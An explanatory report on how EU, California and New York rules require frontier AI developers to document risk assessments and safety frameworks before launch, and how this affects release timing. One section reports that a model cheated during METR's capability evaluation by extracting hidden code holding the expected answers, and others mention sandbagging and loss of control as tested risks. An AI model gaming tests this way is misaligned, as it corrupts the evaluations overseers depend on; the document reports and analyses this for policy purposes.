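# Legal documentation duties before a frontier AI model launch, and how they affect the time to release

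## What the laws require and where the documents fall before a launch

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. After the main training run, its developer usually spends weeks or months on further training, testing and product work before release. Since 2025, developers have also had to prepare legal documents during this period. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers to document how they assess and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and a model escaping human control. Developers must publish these documents or give them to an authority by the time a model is released.

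The time the documentation takes matters to the companies because they compete on release dates. It also matters to anyone who cares about the testing, because the weeks before launch are the last chance to keep a model off the market if it tests badly.

### From the end of training to launch

The pre-release interval is the time between the end of a model's main training run and its first release to outside users. Developers divide that time differently and overlap much of the work, so the order below is approximate.

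The main training run produces a model with broad knowledge that is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This produces many versions, from which the developer picks a release candidate, the version it intends to launch unless testing changes the decision. The choice affects the paperwork because a risk report has to describe the model customers will get, and switching candidates late can make finished test results out of date.

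Risk testing comes next, though some of it usually starts earlier, on less finished versions of the model. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the main methods: benchmarks, red teaming (people try to provoke harmful behaviour) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Outside evaluators may also test the model before launch. The California and New York laws do not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so it does not trigger the launch-day duties.

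The developer chooses safeguards based on the test results. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters or limit who gets access, and then test again. Meanwhile, other teams prepare the server capacity, pricing, app and API. Outside users get the model at launch, but developers can use it internally long before then, and this internal use carries its own reporting duties.

### System cards came before the laws

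Developers were publishing safety reports at launch before they were required to. In 2018, researchers at Google proposed the model card, a short document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. A system card is a longer document that covers risk tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other leading developers later did the same.

California's SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The legislature objected that some developers reported inconsistently or in too little detail. SB 53 builds on the existing practice by letting a developer meet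 its reporting duty inside a larger document, "including a system card or model card", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same provision.

A company that already published a full system card on launch day may need to do little more under state law than check that the card covers everything on the statutory list. A company that used to publish its card weeks late, or not at all, has more to change.

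### Three laws side by side

The EU AI Act dates from 2024. Much of it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, sorts uses of AI by risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to high-risk ones such as software that sifts job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of "systemic-risk" models, the EU's class for the most capable ones.

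Developers have a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET found the Act unclear about what that means in practice. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts prepared it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is an adequate tool for compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

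Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET considers the incentive strong because regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign. A developer who doesn't sign must still meet all the Act's requirements and demonstrate compliance another way. The document deadlines in the table's EU column are commitments that signatories make under the Code.

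The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

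California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect on 1 January 2026 (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes the law's duties and penalties more fully.

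New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, then signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to the Californian law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and long passages of the two texts now match almost word for word. As of 6 December 2026, the RAISE Act is not yet in force. In September the state announced that it would start directing developers to register in November, as *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported. Registration has since opened, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General has set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

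| | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose AI models; safety duties only for systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
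| Main documents | Safety framework; Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards; technical documentation | Safety framework; transparency report on each model | Safety framework; transparency report; disclosure statement about the company |
| Who receives them | AI Office; the public gets summaries only in some cases | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website; the disclosure statement goes to the Department of Financial Services |
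| Deadline relative to launch | Framework at least two weeks before; Model Report before release | Transparency report before or at the same time as deployment | Same for the transparency report; disclosure statement on file before developing, deploying or operating a model |
| Adoption | Act 2024; Code 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 |
| Application | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
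| Enforcement | AI Office, from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones | Attorney General, from 1 January 2026; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services, from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Main sources | Future of Life Institute; CSET | AGORA; Mayer Brown | New York State Senate; Davis Polk |

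Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the Californian and New York laws. Like those laws, the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires the transparency report before or at the same time as deployment. It also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state AI law. Because the audit is due each year rather than at each launch, a developer would not have to delay a model until the audit was finished.

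### Publishing, filing and waiting for consent

A law can require a developer to publish a document by launch, file it with an authority by launch, or submit it and wait for the authority's consent before launching. These three requirements can affect the release date very differently, but people arguing about AI regulation often confuse them.

California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a model. A developer can therefore post the report and release the model at the same time, and no official has to read the report first.

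In the EU, a signatory files its main documents with the AI Office. It submits its complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and its Model Report before release. The technical documentation must be complete before the model reaches the EU market, but the AI Office sees it only on request. CSET regrets that so little of this becomes public. A signatory must publish summaries only if its model may pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

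New York's disclosure statement is also a filing, although the requirement is worded like a licensing rule. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement mostly covers the company's identity, its owners and its contacts for officials. The developer pays a share of the department's costs and renews the statement every two years or when the information changes, so one statement can cover several launches. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day, according to Davis Polk.

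None of the three laws requires a developer to submit evidence and wait for a regulator's approval before release, as a drug company must. The Code says a developer should release a model only once all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels, but the developer makes that judgment itself, against limits it set in advance. A cautious company might still choose to hold a launch while the AI Office asked questions about a Model Report, though this would be hard to see from outside.

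Some duties are not tied to a launch. Large frontier developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and must review their safety frameworks every year. Reports of serious incidents are due within 15 days in California and will be due within 72 hours in New York. This work takes staff time, and some of it will fall in the busy weeks before a release, but no release has to wait for it.

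### How a duty can move the launch date

How long a document delays a launch depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that must be done one after another and so sets the earliest possible launch date. The hours it takes to write the document are a poor guide to that delay.

In a hypothetical case, a developer picks its release candidate on day 0. Risk testing will take 28 days and product work 42, and the two can run in parallel, so the earliest launch is day 42. If the developer must also write a report that takes seven days after the last test result, the report will be ready on day 35. It adds expense but doesn't delay the launch, because it is written while product work continues.

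If product work had needed only 28 days, the same report would have been on the critical path, finishing last and delaying the launch from day 28 to day 35. The developer could avoid most of that delay by drafting the report during the tests and leaving blanks for the final results. Much of a transparency report can be written early because it covers things like supported languages and intended uses, which the product team knows well before launch.

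A consent requirement is harder to fit into the launch schedule. If an authority had 30 days to review the finished report, the launch in the original case would slip from day 42 to day 65, and faster drafting could shorten only the time before submission.

A duty can also fix the order of steps. Under the Code, a signatory has to finish identifying, analysing and judging systemic risks before the model reaches the EU market. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process, with no set limit on the number of rounds. The framework has to be in place at least two weeks before launch, though this deadline probably matters most for a developer's first systemic-risk model, since later models can rely on the existing framework.

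How long a fixed order delays a release depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. A company that always finished its risk tests before release faces no delay. One that would have launched first and completed the tests afterwards could be delayed by up to the time the remaining tests take, even if the report took only an afternoon to write.

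## Working out which laws apply and when their clocks start

Whether these laws cover a model depends mostly on how many operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) its developer used to train it. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 operations. The EU's thresholds are lower, at 10^25 for systemic risk and 10^23 for a general-purpose model. A developer also has to determine what counts as a launch, because the EU and the two states define it differently.

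### The European thresholds

The lowest threshold is 10^23 operations. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it can still qualify if it is capable across a wide range of tasks, and a model above it can fall outside the definition if it is too narrow. The guidelines' example of a narrow model is one that can only transcribe speech, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

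Training a model with more than about 10^23 FLOP brings in the basic European documentation duties: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Frontier models are far enough above this threshold that their developers don't need to worry about borderline cases.

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as systemic-risk, using criteria such as its number of users and benchmark performance. A model trained with 9×10^24 operations is therefore probably outside the stricter rules for systemic-risk models, but its developer can't be sure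 it will stay outside them.

Under recital 111 of the Act, the European count of training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes) and other work meant to improve the model before deployment.

### Notifying the Commission during training

Article 52(1) gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or once "it becomes known" that it will. The second trigger usually comes first, because a company that has reserved the chips can work out the total compute in advance. According to the guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the guidelines explicitly state that notification may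 be due before training is complete.

The two-week clock can start before training does. Suppose a developer reserves 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and expects to get 40% of that peak in practice. The cluster would perform about 7×10^23 operations a day, passing 10^25 on the fifteenth day of training and reaching about 4×10^25 in a 60-day run. If the developer settles this plan on 1 February and starts training on 1 March, it knows on 1 February that the model will pass the threshold, so its two weeks end on 15 February. If the two weeks ran from the actual crossing, the deadline would be at the end of March.

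When a developer "knows" it will cross the threshold is somewhat debatable, because chip deliveries slip and companies abandon runs. But a developer whose plan exceeds the threshold several times over would struggle to claim it didn't know once the run had started.

The filing is small. According to PPC Land, it must include the estimated amount of computing and the method behind the estimate. The training team will have worked out both for its own purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to contact the AI Office, which has practical guidance on how to notify. Developers can continue training without waiting for an answer. Ordinarily, the notification has months of slack before it could delay the release.

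A developer may cross the 10^25-operation threshold unexpectedly. Suppose it plans and finishes a run of 9×10^24 operations, then finds that reinforcement learning works so well that it uses another 2×10^24. The model is now at 1.1×10^25, perhaps only weeks before launch. Notifying the Commission is still easy and would not delay the launch by itself. But the developer also needs the full set of systemic-risk documents and assessments, and it may have started none of them, which could delay the launch.

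Outsiders do not see the notification, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. A model's listing would show that the Commission knows about it, but not whether the developer notified the Commission within the two weeks.

### Who is covered in California and New York

Both state laws define a frontier model, in the same words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations on the main run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, at 1.1×10^26, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

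A company becomes a frontier developer before it has a frontier model. It qualifies when it starts a training run in which it intends to use enough computing to produce one. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

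Revenue then determines whether a developer has the heavier or the lighter duties. The $500 million test counts all the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a small AI laboratory controlled by a big retailer would count as large. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 therefore becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, possibly with a model halfway through training, and must have a published safety framework from that date.

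A developer can train a model with more than 10^26 operations while its revenue is below $500 million. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or around $140 million at two dollars an hour. A well-funded start-up could spend that before it had many customers. It would have to provide the basic transparency report but none of the risk summaries. New York's civil penalties would not apply to it either, because the bill on the New York State Senate's site limits them to large frontier developers.

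The laws also differ in where they apply. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, with exceptions for academic research at accredited colleges and for Empire AI, a public research consortium. That wording could plausibly include a model that a few engineers work on from a Manhattan office. A large developer's disclosure statement would then be due well before any customer sees the model.

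California's definitions do not mention location. A court would presumably still require some connection with the state, but most leading American developers have one through offices or customers there. This requirement is more likely to matter for a foreign company that posts a model online for anyone to download. In the EU, a company that supplies its model to the market there has the same duties whether or not it has a European office.

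### What counts as a launch

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. In California and New York, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access given mainly to evaluate the model or help develop it doesn't count.

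| Who has access | Placed on the EU market? | Deployed under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own staff | Usually not, but see below | No |
| Outside experts who test the model | Probably not, if testing comes before any commercial supply | No, if evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Selected customers who use it in their work | Yes, if the supply reaches the Union market | Yes |
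| The general public | Yes, if people in the Union can get it | Yes |

Internal use is the least settled of these in Europe. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that summarises staff meetings is clearly exempt, but one that runs behind a product on sale in Europe is not. The recital doesn't settle whether the exemption covers an unreleased model that a company relies on to write most of its product's code. The state laws are simpler because internal use never counts as deployment.

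The state laws have a clearer rule for outside testers than the AI Act does. They go by the primary purpose of the access, while the AI Act has a general exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that spends two weeks probing a model for dangerous abilities is clearly evaluating it, but a company that serves its own customers with a "preview" every day is using the model, even if it sends back comments. A bank that tries a model on real work for a month before deciding whether to buy it is a harder case, and it seems defensible to call that either evaluation or use.

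Neither definition depends on the number of customers. A release to ten selected companies can start the same clocks as a release to everyone.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It did not offer the model to the general public.

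This looks like deployment under the Californian definition. The recipients were third parties using Mythos to examine software. Evaluating the model was not the main reason they had it, although Anthropic no doubt learned something about it from their experience. If Mythos was a frontier model, its transparency report was due by the time the first of these organisations got access, and holding back the public release did not give Anthropic more time.

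Whether Mythos was a frontier model depends on how much compute Anthropic used to train it, a figure the company has not published. It probably was, for reasons given below.

Whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market depends on where the recipients were. One organisation using it in the Union as part of a commercial arrangement would have been enough, even if access was free. If there was none, Mythos was not yet on that market, and the documents tied to placement were not yet due. The Article 52 notification depends on training instead. A developer that planned to keep a model out of Europe could argue that Article 52 did not apply, but one that expected to sell there later could not safely wait to notify.

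California was also the only one of the three jurisdictions that could have penalised a missing document that month. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and the RAISE Act was not in force.

### Most Claude models may fall below the state line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the laws count operations the same way, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California or New York law.

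Kaplan's figure seems to include the reinforcement learning that the state laws count, as well as pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage. According to a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure covers post-training and reinforcement learning. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying it used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases, so small differences in accounting would not push all of these models over that threshold.

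Larger differences in how training computing is counted might change which laws apply. According to the research group Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training computing when the EU drafted its Act, but developers now also rely on synthetic data and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Rules often leave this computing out. The EU's count includes the computing used to generate synthetic data. The state laws do not mention it, and whether it belongs to the "original training run" is debatable. Distillation is even harder to account for. If a company spends 3×10^26 operations on a large model and 5×10^25 on a smaller one that learns from it, the smaller model's total under the natural reading of the state text is 5×10^25, even though it owes much of its ability to the larger one.

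Continued training, by contrast, can push a model over the threshold, because the compute from earlier runs counts too. A series of modest updates can therefore add up to more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic probably trains its models this way. He also notes that Kaplan said only that "most" models were below the threshold, so Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, could be above it. His estimates for particular models are guesses, but his reading of "most" is sound, because Kaplan could have said "all" if every model had been below the threshold.

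A single model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it needs a safety framework even if its other models fall below the threshold. The framework only has to cover its frontier models, and the transparency report is due only when it deploys one of them. State law would therefore not require a system card for a Claude model below the threshold, at launch or later. Anthropic publishes these cards anyway, so a late one would depart from the company's practice but would not break California law.

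An outsider usually can't tell which case applies, because developers rarely publish training totals for individual models. Kaplan's figure is for a group, with no exceptions named.

The EU is less exposed to this problem because its systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 operations, so a model can fall well short of 10^26 and still face the full European duties. But the same trend could eventually bring strong models under 10^25 too. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third, a model that once took 3×10^26 operations would take 10^26, and after two more such improvements it would take about 10^25.

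By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict whether they will cross a computing threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify. The state's November recommendations go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These are still proposals, and the threshold remains 10^26 for now.

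### Older models and companies that did not sign the Code

The EU's extension to 2 August 2027 applies to individual models, so a company with an old model on sale gets no extra time for a new one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the 2 August cut-off, so GPT-5 doesn't get the extension unless it legally counts as a further version of an earlier model. How much a developer can change an old model before it needs new documents is a separate question.

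The state laws have no equivalent extension for transparency reports, but one would make little difference because the report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model already on sale when the law takes effect needs no report until the developer deploys a substantially modified version. A frontier model that launches in New York in December 2026, before that state's law takes effect, needs no New York report, but it does need a California report if the developer also deploys it there.

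The Commission's list of signatories at the start of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on safety frameworks and Model Reports. It has to show compliance another way for the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

A company that, like Meta, signed none of the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code, and they warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code's deadlines, including the one for the safety framework, don't apply to such a company, but it still owes the Article 52 notification and the technical documentation because the Act itself requires them. Refusing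 to sign doesn't obviously save time. A developer with a good process of its own might avoid some rewriting, but it would have to explain that process to a regulator that uses the Code as its point of comparison.

### Three invented models

Suppose three companies each launch their first model in March 2027, when all three laws will be in force. Each sells its model in the EU, California and New York, keeps the weights private, has signed the whole Code, and had $2 billion in revenue in 2026.

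| Training operations | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6×10^25 | All of the above, plus notification, safety framework and Model Report | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2×10^26 | Same as for 6×10^25 | Safety framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Same as California, plus disclosure statement |

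The first company would have to double its training compute before it had to notify the Commission, unless the Commission designated the model on other grounds.

Anthropic may be in the second company's position with several of its 2026 models. The second company has all the European duties but no state duties, however capable its model is. Another 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the model to the state threshold, and anything beyond that would make a transparency report due on launch day.

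If the third company had revenue of $300 million instead of $2 billion, it would need only the basic transparency report in each state, with no risk summaries, state safety framework or disclosure statement. Its European duties would not change. Its first deadline would come very early, because the model would pass 10^25 operations when training was 5% complete, and the company would have known from its plans before the run began that this would happen.

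## Completing the safety framework and the risk assessment

Launch documents mostly describe work that the developer has already done. To write them, the developer needs a safety framework that sets out how it judges severe risks, and the results of a risk assessment that applies the framework to the new model. The developer can finish the framework months before launch. Much of the risk assessment falls in the pre-release interval because it depends on the model itself, so it is more likely than the framework to delay the release.

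### What the framework contains

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, sets out the European requirements for the framework. Much of the framework concerns risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards the company would need at each. The company also forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It chooses points during development for quick tests, assigns responsibility for risk within the company, and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

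Anthropic, for instance, has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run the whole operation alone and develop new attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them places the model in Tier 1 but notes that it is getting closer to Tier 2.

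California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of SB 53, lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. The table compares most of them with the Code but leaves out the use of national and international standards, the process for updating the framework, and internal governance.

| Topic | Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
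| Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | Thresholds, with or without several tiers |
| Forecast of reaching the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Safeguards | What each tier would call for | How the developer applies them after its assessments |
| Decision to launch | Criteria for an acceptable risk, with reasons | How the developer reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding |
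| Outside evaluators | A separate rule requires them, with exceptions | How the developer uses them |
| Internal use | Part of the general rule on proceeding | A topic of its own |
| Theft of model weights; serious incidents | Separate commitments | Topics in the framework |
| Who reads it | AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |

New York's framework must cover the same ten topics as California's. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the two required frameworks identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, which is true of the list of topics, but the difference in wording could matter for a vague framework. A promise to consult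 outside experts "where appropriate" describes an approach, but it would give little detail about how the company handles outside testing.

A developer can avoid the question by writing one document that meets the strictest wording. Anthropic already uses a single Frontier Compliance Framework for both California's law and the EU Code. New York's law should therefore require some edits to the framework but little new analysis.

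### When the framework is due

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission or at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. The four-week deadline comes first if the developer notifies the Commission more than six weeks before launch, and most developers should notify much earlier than that.

The developer in the earlier example notifies on 15 February and starts training on 1 March. It must confirm its framework by 15 March, two weeks into training. This seems useful for safety, because the developer has to choose its tiers before it knows how the model will perform. It can change them later, but it must then record what it changed and why.

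"Confirmed" means the framework has received the approvals the company's own rules require. A finished draft doesn't count, so a company whose risk committee meets monthly could spend most of the four weeks waiting for a meeting.

The two-week deadline matters when a developer discovers late that its model is above the threshold. If it notifies the Commission three weeks before the planned launch and has no framework, it has one week to write and approve one. If that takes three weeks, the framework is ready on the planned launch day and the launch slips by two weeks.

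The two-week gap between confirming the framework and launching the model is the closest thing in the Code to a waiting period. The AI Office gets access to the framework within five business days of confirmation, so it might have only about a week with it before launch. It doesn't have to approve the framework or reply, and the developer can use the two weeks for testing and product work.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

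The full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before launch in the EU starts by identifying the risks. Four are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

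The developer then looks for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen.

The state laws are narrower, covering only "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This excludes manipulation, and seems to exclude a model that helps a human hacker step by step, because a person is directing the attack. A developer that has done the European assessment will therefore have covered most of what the states require, but preparing only for the states will leave gaps in Europe.

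The developer then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the harm would unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a label such as "moderate". Staff can gather much of the background information and write most of the harm scenarios while the model is still training.

Testing takes more time close to launch. Evaluators have to try about as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, which can mean giving the model better tools or training it further. They need access to a version with few or no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also have to attack the safeguards and watch for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

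Even after the tests have run, the results can be hard to interpret. In June, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time (METR, 2026). But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

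### Deciding whether to proceed

The developer now compares the results with the criteria in its framework and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to include a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests failed to bring out, improvements after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards.

The GPT-5.6 Sol results show why a margin matters. If a company had set a threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours, the model would have been far below or far above it, depending on how the company counted the cheating. METR had to rely on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the level in OpenAI's framework at which AI self-improvement becomes most dangerous.

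Anthropic faced a similar problem in September. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are plausible, but the safety margin exists for uncertain results like this one, and a stricter company could have treated the model as Tier 2 until it had a better test.

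Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so an unacceptable result can also stop work inside the company. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

A dangerous capability doesn't by itself rule out a launch, because safeguards can reduce the risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. It also tightened internal use, pausing work that did not meet its new safeguards until staff had fixed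 it. OpenAI describes these steps as part of its own framework, but they are the kind of measures intended under the Code.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which it put down to the large increase in the model's capabilities, went further.

Fixing and retesting a safeguard can take a long time. Suppose tests on the release candidate show that people can get past a filter on biology questions. If engineers need ten business days to build a better filter and evaluators then need five to try to get past it, the fix adds three weeks of work. That work may well be on the critical path, since nobody knew it was necessary until the first round of tests ended.

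### What the 20 business days mean

Appendix 3.4 of the Code commits a signatory to giving its evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The commitment to provide adequate time is firm, but the 20-day figure is only illustrative. A developer that takes 12 days has not automatically broken the Code, but it would need a good explanation, such as that it ran a familiar test on a model much like its last one. Five days for a new test of a risk the company had never measured would be much harder to defend. Some methods need more than 20 days.

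All of this matters only to companies that signed the Code. Even for them, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the chapter's official text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*). The AI Office could presumably still object to testing that was too hurried for the model.

Without public holidays, 20 business days take 28 calendar days. This work can start more than 28 days before launch because it includes design and debugging, which a team can do on earlier versions of the model. Different teams can also test different risks at the same time. A team that spends 12 of those business days preparing on earlier versions needs only eight more once the developer has picked the release candidate.

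### How far earlier tests count

The Code lets a developer skip parts of the assessment that it has already done for the same model, as long as the earlier work is "still appropriate". A literature review on biological weapons will usually stay useful for months, but a test score from before a long round of reinforcement learning may not, because the training could have made the model more capable. Under a lighter regime, a developer may not need outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

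OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against attacks that people had found in earlier testing periods. This saved the work of finding those attacks again, but the company still had to run them on the new model to get new results.

A developer also can't assume that last year's tests will suit this year's model. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI built at least two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, partly to see whether good behaviour carried over to situations the model had not trained on. New tests take time to design and debug, and the 20 days include that time.

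### State law relies on the developer's own promises

California and New York require a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. When it launches a model, the developer must also summarise the assessments it made under that framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Neither state sets a minimum testing time or requires any particular test or the use of outside evaluators.

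How much time state law adds therefore depends largely on what the company promised in its framework. If it promised four weeks of outside testing, launching after two could bring a penalty from the Attorney General. If it promised only to test its models before release, two weeks would be enough, and two days might be too.

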